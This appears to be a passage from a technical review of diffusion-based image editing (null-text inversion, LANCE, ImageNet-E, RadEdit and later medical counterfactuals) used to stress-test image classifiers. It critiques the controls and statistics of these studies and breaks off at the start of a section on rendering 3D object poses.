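With w = 1, this is the prediction for the caption. Stable Diffusion's default, w = 7.5, gives 7.5 times the caption's prediction minus 6.5 times the prediction for the empty text, which magnifies the errors. Mokady and colleagues found that inverting a photograph with a high w leaves visible artifacts and can produce noise unlike the random noise the model normally starts from, which makes the photograph harder to edit. Inverting with w = 1 gives more suitable noise, but the edit itself still needs a high w, which makes the regenerated image drift away from the photograph.

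Mokady and colleagues therefore invert with w = 1, record the whole series of noisy images z*₀ to z*_T, and then adjust the empty text until guided generation follows this series back to the photograph. Beginning at the noisiest step, the program looks for the embedding ∅ₜ that minimises

‖z*ₜ₋₁ − zₜ₋₁(z̄ₜ, ∅ₜ, C)‖²

Here z̄ₜ is the image that the steps so far have produced, and zₜ₋₁(z̄ₜ, ∅ₜ, C) is the result of one guided DDIM step from it. Once the program has found a good ∅ₜ, it takes that step and starts the next search from ∅ₜ. Each step therefore has its own embedding of the empty text. The network's weights and the caption's embedding do not change, so the model still responds normally to a new caption, and one inversion can be reused for any number of edits. In Mokady and colleagues' timings, 500 rounds of optimisation took just under two minutes.

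*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) gives an account of what this search finds. The guided step lands on the recorded series when the prediction for ∅ₜ equals the prediction for the caption, so the optimised "empty" text is approximately the caption itself. If ∅ₜ equals C, then

ε̃ = 7.5 · ε̂(C) − 6.5 · ε̂(C) = ε̂(C)

and the guidance cancels out, as long as the caption is unchanged.

### Changing the table and little else

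To turn the table into marble, the program starts from the recovered noise and generates the picture again with the new caption. Hertz and colleagues' prompt-to-prompt method keeps the layout by reusing attention maps from the original run. When one word replaces another, the program uses the original maps Mₜ in the early, noisy steps (t ≥ τ) and the new caption's own maps in the later ones (t < τ). In the early steps, "marble" gets the same weight at each position that "wooden" had. When the edit adds a phrase, as with the thunderstorm, only the words that both captions share keep their old maps. In one of Hertz and colleagues' examples, changing "bicycle" to "car" still produced a bicycle because the program used the old maps in every step.

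LANCE reuses the maps between words and image for 80% of the steps. It also reuses self-attention maps, which relate positions in the image to one another, for a fraction f of the steps. The results are very sensitive to f. Changing a wooden table to marble can leave its outline exactly the same, but adding a thunderstorm changes much of the picture and needs a smaller f. LANCE tries six values of f between 0.4 and 0.9 and uses CLIP to check the resulting images.

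The main check is directional similarity, which measures whether the image changed in the same direction as its caption. If x and x′ are the original and edited images, c and c′ their captions, and E_I and E_T CLIP's vectors for images and texts, the similarity is

cos(E_I(x′) − E_I(x), E_T(c′) − E_T(c))

Prabhu and colleagues define the score as 1 minus this cosine, which makes it a distance, but their algorithm keeps images that score above 0.2. Read literally, this rule keeps every image with a cosine below 0.8, including images that changed in the opposite direction from the caption. They cite *InstructPix2Pix* for the threshold, where Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) use 0.2 as a minimum similarity when they filter pairs of images. A copy of the *InstructPix2Pix* code on Hugging Face computes the plain cosine, and the README for the Hoffman Lab's *LANCE* code mentions techniques borrowed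 from *InstructPix2Pix*. The "1 −" is therefore probably an error in the paper, and the program probably keeps the images that changed in the same direction as the caption.

An edited image must also resemble the original photograph and match its new caption better than the old one. These checks can still miss unwanted changes. *EditCLIP* (2025) argues that CLIP-based measures, including directional ones, mainly assess whether an editor made the requested change. A picture with a convincing marble table but a distorted puck might well pass the checks.

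### Accuracy on the edited photographs

Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE on Hard ImageNet, 15 ImageNet classes, including "dog sled", "howler monkey" and "seat belt", for which classifiers rely heavily on an object's surroundings. Each class has 50 validation photographs. After filtering, 781 edited images remained. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent for four sets of images. The reconstructions are photographs that were inverted and regenerated with their captions unchanged, and the random edits replace an arbitrary word of the caption.

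| Model | Photographs | Reconstructions | Random edits | LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86 | 79.86 | 78.81 | 74.01 |
| ViT-B | 85.42 | 85.42 | 81.91 | 79.00 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42 | 85.24 | 85.79 | 81.18 |
| CLIP | 56.25 | 55.90 | 50.13 | 48.27 |

All four models lost accuracy on the LANCE edits, from 4.2 points for ConvNeXt to 8.0 for CLIP. Prabhu and colleagues call for tests tailored to a particular model in place of fixed benchmarks, but their algorithm does not use the model being tested to make or filter images, and all four were given the same test.

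With 781 images, chance alone can move a score by a few points. The standard error of an accuracy p on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.6 points for ResNet-50 on the LANCE edits. The photographs contribute a similar error. The scores on the photographs fit a set of 576 (460 correct out of 576 is 79.86%), but the 15 classes contain 750, and Prabhu and colleagues do not explain the difference. If we treat the edits and the photographs as independent samples, the standard error of ResNet-50's drop is 2.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 10.3 points. ConvNeXt's interval runs from 0.3 to 8.2. All four drops are larger than chance would easily produce, but their sizes are uncertain, and the data do not show that CLIP is more fragile than ConvNeXt.

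This calculation is approximate because edited versions of the same photograph are not independent of one another. Prabhu and colleagues measure the accuracy drop by comparing average accuracy on all the edited images with average accuracy on all the originals. Comparing each edited image with its own original would be more precise, and being able to do this is the main advantage of starting from photographs.

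Comparing whole sets can show a drop in accuracy even when the edits do no harm. The filters left more images in some classes than in others, with many for "swimming cap" and few for "hockey puck". Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of the photographs in one class and 70% in another, with 50 photographs in each, so it scores 80% overall. If the filters keep 20 edited images from the first class and 80 from the second, and no edit affects any answer, the new score is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 70 = 74%. This 6-point drop, about as large as ResNet-50's, comes only from the change in the mix of classes. Edited images of swimming caps were also harder than most for the models, perhaps because of the edits or perhaps because the class was already difficult.

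Comparing LANCE with a baseline of random edits gives some idea of how much its results depend on LLaMA's choice of changes. In the baseline, a language model replaces one word of the caption, and the edited image must match the new word better than the old one. Measured by top-1 accuracy, LANCE's edits were harder than the random ones for all four models, and Prabhu and colleagues take this as evidence that structured edits make a better stress test. Measured by top-5 accuracy, however, the random edits were slightly harder for ResNet-50 and CLIP.

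The random set is also smaller. Its scores are consistent with 387 images, and ConvNeXt is the only model for which the gap between the two kinds of edit is as large as two standard errors. Random edits lowered CLIP's score by 6.1 points, compared with 8.0 for LANCE's edits, and ViT-B's by 3.5, compared with 6.4. This loss can't be attributed entirely to damage from the editor, because a random edit also changes what the picture shows. Neither of the two constraints that Prabhu and colleagues list for random edits prevents an edit from changing the class name, so some of the loss may come from wrong labels.

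### What the reconstruction control rules out

The reconstructions test whether inversion and regeneration alone reduce accuracy. ResNet-50 and ViT-B scored the same on them as on the 576 photographs, while ConvNeXt got one fewer right and CLIP two fewer. Some individual answers may have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but inversion and regeneration barely reduced overall accuracy.

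The control has a blind spot, however, which follows from the result in *Negative-prompt Inversion*. With the original caption, guidance nearly cancels out, so the reconstruction is made with hardly any guidance. With an edited caption C′, and ∅ₜ still close to the original C, the combined prediction is

ε̃ ≈ ε̂(C) + 7.5 · (ε̂(C′) − ε̂(C))

The second term magnifies the difference between the two captions, and it is zero when they are the same. If strong guidance makes colours too vivid or surfaces too smooth, the damage therefore appears in the edited images but not in the control reconstructions, whose captions are unchanged.

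A better control for this purpose would be an edit that changes the caption but should leave the picture's content unchanged, such as replacing "wooden table" with "timber table". LANCE's filter deliberately rejects such near-synonyms, but a few hundred of them would have shown how much editing alone lowers accuracy.

Prabhu and colleagues also report the FID from the original photographs, which is 13.6 for the reconstructions, 51.6 for the random edits and 55.4 for LANCE's edits. They consider these values reasonable. But a set that includes paintings and thunderstorms should differ from ordinary photographs, so a high FID could reflect intended changes, damage or both. FID also tends to be too high for sets of only a few hundred images.

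### Backgrounds and dog breeds

Accuracy changes only when an edit alters the model's first choice. To detect smaller effects, Prabhu and colleagues compare the confidence p that the model gives to the correct class y before and after the edit:

Δp = |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

By this measure, background edits had the largest effect, followed by changes of domain, and ResNet-50 was among the more sensitive models. Because the measure uses the absolute change in confidence, an edit that raises confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 counts as much as one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5. That suits Prabhu and colleagues, who want to find features that help a classifier for the wrong reasons as well as features that mislead it. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an edit harms the classifier. Meaningless fluctuations also raise the average, because they never cancel out, so a fair reading would first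 subtract the Δp of the reconstructions.

The high value for backgrounds agrees with earlier experiments by Xiao and colleagues, who pasted objects onto new backgrounds. But comparing the values for different nuisances isn't fair, because a new background changes more of the picture than a new adjective does. A background edit also needs a smaller f, which gives the generator more freedom to change the object too. Human raters gave background edits the lowest marks for success, partly because some had altered the wrong region. Comparing background and adjective edits that changed similar amounts of the image would be more informative.

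Prabhu and colleagues then look for a classifier's weaknesses on particular classes. For each edit, they compute the difference between CLIP's vectors for the old and new words. They then group similar edits with k-means clustering and examine the groups with the highest average Δp. ResNet-50 was sensitive to the colour of the background for "howler monkey" and to the domain of the image for "sunglasses".

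The best-known example is the class "dog sled". ResNet-50 correctly classified a photograph of a sled pulled by huskies but misclassified it when the huskies were changed to schnauzers. Its confidence also dropped when other common sledding breeds replaced the huskies. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that the training photographs contain few schnauzers pulling sleds, so the model may have learned the dogs' breed as part of the class. Ordinary validation photographs would hardly reveal this, because most presumably show the usual breeds too.

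This method works well for finding hypotheses, since nobody had to think of dog breeds beforehand. But the evidence for any one hypothesis is thin. There are 75 clusters, five for each of 15 classes, with an average of about ten images each, so some of the clusters with the largest effects will be there by luck. The remedy is to test the finding on images that weren't used to discover it. Prabhu and colleagues did something close to this with "sunglasses". They applied the change from photograph to painting throughout Hard ImageNet, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell in every class except "baseball player". This shows that the weakness on paintings is general, as Geirhos and colleagues' repainted images had already suggested, and not specific to sunglasses. A similar follow-up for "dog sled" would change the breed in many new photographs of sleds.

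### Did the named change cause the failure?

Prabhu and colleagues say that their method gives causal insight into failures. This is true in one sense, because a trained classifier always gives the same answer for the same pixels. If its answer differs between a photograph and the edited version, the edit caused the difference. Comparing unrelated sets of pictures cannot establish that. But the finding about dog sleds is a claim about the breed, and the edit may have changed more than the breed. If the generator also shortened the harness or blurred the sled, either change might have lowered the confidence.

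Prabhu and colleagues found clear cases of such confounding shifts in their own images. When "woman" became "lifeguard", the generator also changed the person's apparent gender and added muscles. When "people" became "athletes", it changed their apparent race. The researchers attributed most of the images that raters found objectionable to biases in the generator. They then inspected all 781 images for similar problems and removed eight more, though an inspection for stereotypes could have missed other defects, such as a blurred sled.

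In another example, a photograph from the class "miniskirt", the edit from "woman" to "middle-aged woman" also changed the woman's clothes, including the labelled skirt. A drop in confidence might then look like sensitivity to age when the different skirt caused it. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that such an image is not strictly a counterfactual, but argue that such failures are too rare to explain much of the measured drop. This argument is more persuasive for the average over 781 images than for a cluster of ten, where two or three bad edits could create the whole effect.

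For seat belts, ResNet-50 was sensitive to edits of the vehicle type, even though Prabhu and colleagues describe the visible change as barely perceptible. The model may be responding to faint cues that people overlook, or equally to some other trace of the edit. The clustering can't distinguish these explanations because it groups the images by the words that changed in the caption.

Some accompanying changes are not errors. When Brooks and colleagues added boats to a picture of a lake, ripples appeared on the water. When they added a city skyline, its reflection appeared too. A real lake with boats has ripples, so an image without them would be a less realistic test. As with the half-submerged benches, the ripples are a confounder only if someone claims that the boats alone confused the classifier.

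Near-synonyms would again help with the dog sled. Suppose replacing "huskies" with another breed lowers the average confidence by 0.30, and replacing it with "husky dogs" lowers it by 0.25. Most of the effect would then come from regenerating the dogs rather than from the breed. If "husky dogs" lowered confidence by only 0.02, the breed would be a much better explanation, but someone would still have to check that the sled and harness looked the same.

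### What newer editors improve

Brooks and colleagues' InstructPix2Pix, which predates LANCE, edits photographs without inversion, following instructions such as "make it afternoon". To build the training data, they generated more than 450,000 pairs of captions with a fine-tuned GPT-3 and turned them into pairs of pictures with Stable Diffusion and prompt-to-prompt. For each pair of captions they generated 100 pairs of pictures, reusing attention maps for a random fraction of the steps, and kept at most the four that scored best with CLIP. The trained model edits a photograph in about nine seconds on an A100 data-centre graphics card.

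The model has separate guidance scales for the photograph I and the instruction T:

ε̃ = ε̂(∅, ∅) + s_I · (ε̂(I, ∅) − ε̂(∅, ∅)) + s_T · (ε̂(I, T) − ε̂(I, ∅))

Raising s_I keeps the result closer to the photograph, and raising s_T makes it follow the instruction more strongly. Brooks and colleagues describe these aims as competing. Their failure cases include excessive changes and edits that spread beyond the intended object. The model also links professions with gender when the instruction is to make people look like doctors or flight attendants. As in LANCE, a reconstruction control would not test the part of the formula that makes the edit, because the term multiplied by s_T is zero when the instruction is empty.

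Later editors reconstruct photographs even more accurately. The supplement to *LEDITS++* (2024) reports perfect reconstruction at any setting, apart from negligible rounding errors. This makes the reconstruction control almost worthless, because a classifier will score the same on the photographs and their reconstructions however much the editor damages pictures when it changes them. Researchers who replace LANCE's editor with a newer one therefore need the near-synonym control more than Prabhu and colleagues did.

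The side effects have been harder to remove. In *TweezeEdit*, Mao, Wang and colleagues find that existing editors often follow the new prompt too closely and preserve too little of the source image, which they attribute to starting from inverted noise. *SphereEdit* (2026) describes attention-based edits that spread into neighbouring areas, as when a request for lipstick also alters the cheeks. Null-text inversion is still used. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts it to control visual style, optimising the embedding of a neutral style setting instead of that of the empty text.

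Another response is to limit the editor to part of the image. *LIME* (2025) adds localisation to existing editors, including HIVE, which without LIME changed a person's skin colour while making the requested edit. In the LANCE README, the Hoffman Lab lists localised editing with masks among the features it hopes to add. A mask would keep a new background from altering the puck, but it can't prevent side effects inside the region the editor is allowed to change.

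## Photographs edited with masks: ImageNet-E and medical images

When LANCE changed a wooden table to marble, reusing the attention maps made the puck likely to stay the same but did not guarantee it. An object mask gives much firmer control. The mask is a grid the size of the photograph, with 1 at every pixel that belongs to the object and 0 elsewhere, and the editing program uses it to put the object's original pixels back into the picture. Researchers can use a caption to ask for any change they can describe, but the generator then determines which pixels change. A mask lets them choose those pixels beforehand, but it requires an outline of the object in every photograph.

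Li and colleagues made ImageNet-E (CVPR 2023) using object outlines from ImageNet-S, a collection of masks for ImageNet photographs. They kept only animals, partly because their diffusion model drew people badly. That left 4,352 photographs in 373 classes. They edited each photograph in 11 separate ways (five changes to the background, four to the animal's size, one to its position and one to its rotation), producing 47,872 images.

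### Keeping the animal and redrawing the rest

To change a background, the program adds noise to the photograph, but only up to an intermediate step, so that the new background still resembles the old one. Then it removes the noise step by step. At each step it has two images with about the same amount of noise. One, xᵇ, is the generator's next, slightly cleaner image. The other, xᵒ, is the original photograph with fresh noise added. The program takes the animal from xᵒ and everything else from xᵇ:

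xₜ₋₁ = M ⊙ xᵒₜ₋₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ xᵇₜ₋₁

Here M is the mask and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The noisy animal is part of the generator's input at every step, so the generator can draw grass that fits naturally around its paws. The next blend overwrites any changes the generator makes to the animal. Almost no noise remains at the last step, so the animal looks almost the same as in the photograph.

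Moving an animal leaves a hole where it stood. For changes of size, position and rotation, the program therefore first erases the animal with an inpainting model. It then transforms the animal's pixels together with their mask, and blends the result into the empty background in the same way. A pixel at (x, y) moves to

- size: (s·x + (1 − s)·c₁, s·y + (1 − s)·c₂)
- position: (x + w′, y + h′)
- rotation: (x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ)

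The point (c₁, c₂) is the centre of the animal's bounding box, so scaling by s shrinks or enlarges the animal in place. The shift (w′, h′) is random but keeps the animal inside the frame. The angle θ rotates the animal, presumably around its own centre, but only within the picture plane, so the edited image never shows another side of it.

Making a background simpler or more complex requires a measure of complexity with a gradient, so that the generator can follow it. Li and colleagues use the Fourier transform F, which breaks an image down into waves of different frequencies, and add up the amplitudes A of all the waves:

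L = Σ |A(F(x̂₀))|

L is low for a plain wall and high for a tangle of branches. The program computes L on its current estimate of the finished picture, x̂₀, and shifts the mean of the next denoising step by λ times the step's variance times the gradient of L. Setting λ to 20 makes the background more complex, and setting it to −20 makes it simpler. In the paper's trials, counting only the high frequencies produced noise instead of texture. Doubling a background's contrast also roughly doubles L, so some of the "complex" backgrounds may just have higher contrast.

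### Accuracy under each edit

The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points for ResNet-50 and the average drop for seven ordinary classifiers. The abstract's figure of 9.23 points for complex backgrounds is the average for these seven. Including their seven larger versions lowers it to 8.52.

| Edit | ResNet-50 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added and removed, no edit | 1.97 | 1.34 |
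| Simpler background | 7.30 | 6.19 |
| More complex background | 13.35 | 9.23 |
| Random background from ImageNet | 13.34 | 11.86 |
| Animal as large as possible | 2.71 | 2.23 |
| Animal covers 10% of the image | 7.25 | 5.77 |
| Animal covers 8% | 10.51 | 8.69 |
| Animal covers 5% | 21.26 | 18.34 |
| Animal covers 5%, random position | 26.46 | 22.60 |
| Animal rotated | 25.12 | 18.79 |

Sampling error matters much less here than for LANCE. With 4,352 photographs, the standard error of ResNet-50's 13.35-point drop is about 0.7 points, even if we ignore the pairing of each edit with its original.

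The first row is a reconstruction control, although Li and colleagues count it among the 11 edits. It sets λ to 0, so the program adds noise to the background and removes it without steering the result. Li and colleagues call the loss on this control negligible next to the other drops. It is small for these seven classifiers, but CLIP ViT-B/16 loses 4.88 points. On complex backgrounds, CLIP loses 15.28 points, more than ResNet-50. After subtracting each model's loss on the control, CLIP loses 10.4 points, less than ResNet-50's 11.4.

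Li and colleagues expected objects to be easier to recognise against simpler backgrounds, yet accuracy fell by 6.19 points. Steering in either direction may erase surroundings that help the classifier, or the steering itself may damage the picture. The control can't distinguish these explanations because it was made with the steering off, just as LANCE's reconstructions left out the effect of guidance. Accuracy fell 3 points more with complex backgrounds than with simple ones made with equally strong steering. That difference is a more cautious estimate of the effect of complexity than the full 9.23-point drop for complex backgrounds.

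Shrinking the animal to 5% of the image lowered accuracy far more. In an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for classifiers, 5% is about 50 by 50 pixels, so much of the loss may come from missing detail rather than from a bias toward large animals. The drop for random positions includes this loss, because Li and colleagues moved only animals they had already shrunk to 5%, which have more room to move than large ones. The move itself accounted for about 4 of the 22.6 points.

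The source photographs are also unusually easy. ResNet-50 classified 92.69% of them correctly, compared with 76.15% of ImageNet's whole validation set, and it still scored 79.34% when they were given complex backgrounds. When Li and colleagues repeated two of the edits on 10,919 photographs from 919 classes, the average drop in accuracy rose to 12.22 points for changed backgrounds and 22.21 points for animals and objects resized to fill 5% of the image. If anything, the animal set therefore seems to understate the effect of the edits.

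### Adversarial backgrounds and robust training

The eleventh edit replaces the complexity measure with a classifier's cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x), where y is the correct class. This steers the edit toward backgrounds that make the classifier less confident in the right answer. On these backgrounds the seven models lost 27.87 points on average, three times as much as on complex ones. As with ImageNet-D, a classifier's failures shaped the test images, so this figure doesn't show how often such backgrounds occur in real photographs. The same limitation applies to *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), where edits changed classifiers' outputs substantially but clinicians' diagnoses mostly stayed the same.

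The distinction affects comparisons between robust training methods, because the average in the ImageNet-E paper includes the adversarial backgrounds. The next table lists versions of ResNet-50 with their accuracy on the original photographs and their accuracy drops. The last column averages the drops for the nine ordinary edits, excluding the adversarial edit and the control.

| Training | Photographs | Complex background | Animal at 5% | Adversarial background | Average with adversarial | Average without |
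|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.69 | 13.35 | 21.26 | 29.92 | 15.72 | 14.14 |
| Adversarial training | 81.96 | 13.62 | 25.51 | 37.87 | 18.99 | 16.89 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 91.57 | 12.19 | 24.23 | 33.16 | 16.98 | 15.18 |
| ANT | 91.87 | 11.94 | 21.49 | 35.66 | 16.23 | 14.07 |
| DeepAugment | 92.88 | 12.37 | 21.28 | 32.40 | 15.28 | 13.38 |
| AugMix | 93.50 | 8.38 | 21.42 | 30.49 | 14.70 | 12.95 |
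| Shape-texture debiasing | 93.34 | 11.45 | 19.27 | 27.99 | 14.22 | 12.69 |
| Heavy standard augmentation | 94.55 | 7.38 | 17.46 | 21.89 | 11.82 | 10.70 |

Adversarial training trains the model on images with tiny changes chosen to cause errors, and debiasing uses images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. ANT's average result is worse than standard training's when the adversarial backgrounds are included and about equal when they are excluded. Adversarial training has the worst average in both cases. Training on Stylized-ImageNet slightly reduces the drop in accuracy on complex backgrounds, but increases it for animals that appear small in the image, because their shapes are hard to make out.

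On ImageNet-E, AugMix reduces the accuracy drop on complex backgrounds from 13.35 to 8.38 points, although it brought no gain on ImageNet-D. ImageNet-D's images were selected because models misclassified them, which may have hidden a similar gain, but the two benchmarks also use different generators and backgrounds.

Results for one kind of background may not hold for another. Li and colleagues also placed the animals on strongly patterned backgrounds. On a leopard pattern, the model trained on Stylized-ImageNet lost 28.83 points and the standard model lost 35.52. On the "eight diagrams", a traditional Chinese design, the Stylized-ImageNet model lost more than the standard model, 42.83 points compared with 28.37.

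### What can change outside the mask

An edit that preserves an animal's pixels can still change how the animal fits into the scene. A dog's shadow lies outside its mask, so the generator may redraw, weaken or remove it. The light on the dog's fur comes from the original photograph and may not match the new background. If the edit moves the dog, its old shadow can stay behind on the lawn. Li and colleagues mention that erasing the object can leave traces, and they blend over several noise levels partly to hide them.

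ImageNet-E's size edits change an object's scale relative to its background. Stepping back from a dog on a lawn would make both look smaller in a photograph, but the edit shrinks only the dog, which may end up the size of a mouse beside the grass. Moving the dog to a random position can put it in the sky. The rotation edit also turns only the dog, whereas tilting a camera would tilt the horizon too. The average drop of 18.79 points for rotation therefore reflects both the unfamiliar angle and the implausible scene. Rotating whole photographs by the same angles would help separate the two effects.

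Li and colleagues argue that the edited images stay close to ImageNet. Their evidence is that two methods for detecting unfamiliar images gave similar scores to ImageNet-E and ordinary photographs. Both methods compute their scores from a classifier's outputs or gradients, so they are a poor test of whether a dog could stand where the edit puts it.

### Two masks for one X-ray

In medical images, a mask has to protect more than the edited object, because a disease and its treatment often appear together. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Most X-rays that show a drain therefore also show a pneumothorax, and a classifier may learn to detect the drain instead. Testing for this requires X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax, which make up only 1% of CANDID-PTX, a collection of chest X-rays.

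A diffusion model trained on chest X-rays learns the same association between drains and pneumothorax. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) tried LANCE's mask-free editing with a prompt for a normal X-ray, and the edit removed the drain along with the pneumothorax. Such an image can't show whether a classifier relies on drains, because one that does would still correctly predict "no pneumothorax" and appear robust.

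A single mask around the disease limits unwanted changes to the image but creates a different artefact. Pérez-García and colleagues used one to add a consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material that looks white. The edit left a dark gap between the white area and the heart because nothing outside the mask could change to fit the addition.

RadEdit, published at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2024, has separate masks for what must change and what must not. The edit mask limits where the prompt C has any influence:

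ε̃ = ε̂(∅) + m_edit ⊙ w · (ε̂(C) − ε̂(∅))

Outside the edit mask, only the prediction for the empty text remains. The guidance scale w is 15, twice Stable Diffusion's default, which removes the disease thoroughly without pushing the rest of the image towards the prompt. After each denoising step, the program restores the contents of the keep mask from x*, the series of noisy images that it recorded while inverting the X-ray:

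xₜ₋₁ ← m_keep ⊙ x*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − m_keep) ⊙ xₜ₋₁

The area outside both masks can change slightly so that the edit blends in. For the pneumothorax test, the edit mask covers the pneumothorax and the keep mask covers the drain. Where they overlap, the keep mask overrides the edit mask because the program applies it last, so some of the pneumothorax may remain around the drain. Pérez-García and colleagues assume that such overlaps are rare.

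### Hospitals, chest drains and hidden lungs

Pérez-García and colleagues tested for three kinds of distribution shift. An acquisition shift comes from the equipment or hospital, a manifestation shift from the way a disease appears in the image, and a population shift from the patients. For each test, they compared a model they expected to fail to one trained on more suitable data. If editing artefacts caused the failures, the second model should fail as well.

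In the acquisition test, the first classifier was trained on COVID-positive X-rays from one collection, BIMCV, and negative ones from another, MIMIC-CXR, so it could tell them apart by their markings and framing. The second was trained on positive and negative X-rays from BIMCV alone. The edits removed signs of COVID-19 from BIMCV X-rays and kept everything else. In the manifestation test, the edits removed the pneumothorax but kept the drain. The second classifier in this test was also trained to outline the pneumothorax. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

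| Test | First classifier, real | First classifier, edited | Second classifier, real | Second classifier, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 99.1 | 5.5 | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Pneumothorax | 93.3 | 17.9 | 93.7 | 81.7 |

The first COVID-19 classifier lost 93.6 points (the paper's text rounds this up to 95) and still diagnosed COVID-19 in almost every edited image. The second classifier's results are good evidence that neither artefacts nor incomplete removal of the disease caused most of this loss. But its scores on real and edited X-rays are not directly comparable, because the real test set contains positive and negative X-rays while all 2,774 edited ones count as negative. If the second classifier got 90% of real negative X-rays from BIMCV right, for example, its 76.0% on the edited ones would be a loss of 14 points that comparing the two scores would not reveal. BIMCV includes real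 negative X-rays, but Pérez-García and colleagues used them only for training and validation.

The test split has only 384 COVID-positive X-rays from BIMCV, so unless the researchers edited each one several times, most of the 2,774 edited images come from X-rays that both classifiers had trained on with the label "COVID-19". The first classifier may have memorized some of them, but the second did well on the same images, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the collapse.

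For the pneumothorax test, RadEdit supplied over 600 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax, whereas the real test set had 16. Pérez-García and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for those 16. They could have used them as a rough check, since an accuracy of 17.9% would mean about three correct answers and 81.7% about thirteen.

The population test used models that outline the lungs instead of classifying the image. The edits added fluid, a pacemaker or a consolidation to mostly healthy X-rays, and the Dice score measured how closely each model's outlines overlapped the original ones (100 is a perfect match). The first model was trained mainly on healthy patients, and its score fell from 97.4 to 93.8 with fluid, 85.0 with a pacemaker and 85.9 with a consolidation. The second was trained on many kinds of abnormality, and its score fell from 95.5 to 93.9, 87.3 and 88.1 for the same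 edits. Its drops are smaller partly because it started lower. On the edited X-rays, it scored only 0.1 to 2.3 points higher than the first model.

This test also shows why masks matter, since the original outline is a valid label only if the edit leaves the lung's border in place. When Pérez-García and colleagues added fluid with LANCE's mask-free method, the second model's Dice score fell to about 80, compared with 93.9 for RadEdit. Masks alone aren't enough, however, because the score was still 86.2 when DDIM inversion replaced RadEdit's own inversion method. A test that requires the border to move, such as one with an enlarged heart, needs a redrawn outline even if the edit uses a mask.

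### Medical tests since RadEdit

RadEdit applies its masks to the compressed X-ray, which still has to pass through the decoder. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) measured how much such a process can change areas that should stay the same. Their editor restricts changes during denoising, but pixels in the protected areas differed from the original by 0.0190 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pasting the original pixels back outside a final mask reduced this to 0.0075. The remaining error comes mostly from places where the final mask, which the editor predicts, extends into a protected area. A final paste preserves the pixels outside the mask exactly, but someone still has to check that the mask doesn't include areas that should stay the same.

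General-purpose image editors don't need a mask, which makes them easier to use but makes unintended changes harder to rule out. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used an editor called Nano Banana to remove side markers and labels from 200 chest X-rays. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random pneumonia case higher than a random normal one, barely changed, from 0.965 to 0.967. This classifier therefore did not seem to rely on the markers.

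Peng and colleagues then added a granuloma, a small calcified nodule, to the normal X-rays only, and AUROC fell to 0.957. They attribute the drop to the nodule. But the pneumonia X-rays were not edited this time, so any trace of editing would also have distinguished the two groups. Editing the normal X-rays without changing anything medically relevant would have tested whether such traces contributed to the drop.

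Expert ratings of plausibility are useful here, as long as the experts rate real images too. For *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist rated the realism of 70 mammograms from which an inpainting model had removed the lesion, mixed with 30 real ones. The radiologist often gave middling marks to both kinds, so a middling mark for an edited image doesn't necessarily mean the editing was flawed.

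Masks keep part of an image unchanged, but a different scanner changes every pixel, so Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) worked without masks in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. Their generator, which is not a diffusion model, encodes an X-ray, replaces the scanner's name and decodes the image. They trained 18 pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one of two scanner makers, Philips or IDC, and tested each on real and simulated X-rays from the other. The changes in performance on real and simulated images had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for sharpening the images, the best of the simple alterations.

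The correlation of 0.93 overstates how accurate the simulation was. Performance fell on the Philips X-rays and rose on the IDC ones, so the results form two separate groups, and simulating the direction of each change correctly is enough for a high correlation. Kendall's τ, which compares the order of the classifiers and is 1 for a perfect match, was only 0.49. On mammograms the correlation was 0.69, and the simulation underestimated the largest drop. Stammel and colleagues also trained the generator on images from the target scanners, so a hospital could not use this method to test a classifier on a new scanner until images from that scanner exist.

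## Pose and viewpoint: rendered objects and generated views

ImageNet-E could rotate an animal only within the picture plane, like a printed photograph turned on a table. Viewing the animal from another side or from below would reveal surfaces that the original photograph didn't show.

Take a point (X, Y, Z) on the object, measured from the object's centre, with Z running along the camera's line of sight. If the camera is at distance D and has focal length f, the point appears in the picture at

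(f·X / (D + Z), f·Y / (D + Z))

Rotation in the picture plane changes X and Y but not Z, so a program can apply it to a finished photograph. Turning the object about its vertical axis by an angle θ replaces X with X cos θ + Z sin θ and Z with Z cos θ − X sin θ. The new picture therefore depends on the depth Z, which a photograph doesn't record, and on the colours of surfaces that faced away from the camera.

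A text prompt is an unreliable way to specify the new view. "Seen from below" covers every camera position under the object, and few captions in the training data are likely to give an angle in degrees. Generators also tend to produce the usual views of an object. In *Generating Images with 3D Annotations Using Diffusion Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimated the viewing direction in 120 pictures of cars and buses generated from text alone, and found a strong bias towards certain directions. They had first discarded pictures whose pose their software estimated badly, which may have removed some unusual views and exaggerated the bias.

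Newer generators still make mistakes of this kind. *MindView* (2026) gives each generator six images and a written request. GPT-Image-2 did best of 11 generators on all seven tasks, but in one example it drew a chair too small and too far back for the requested viewpoint.

### Turning a 3D model

A renderer starts from a 3D model, which is a mesh of small triangles with a surface image wrapped around it. To change the pose, the program multiplies each corner v of each triangle by three rotation matrices and adds a shift T:

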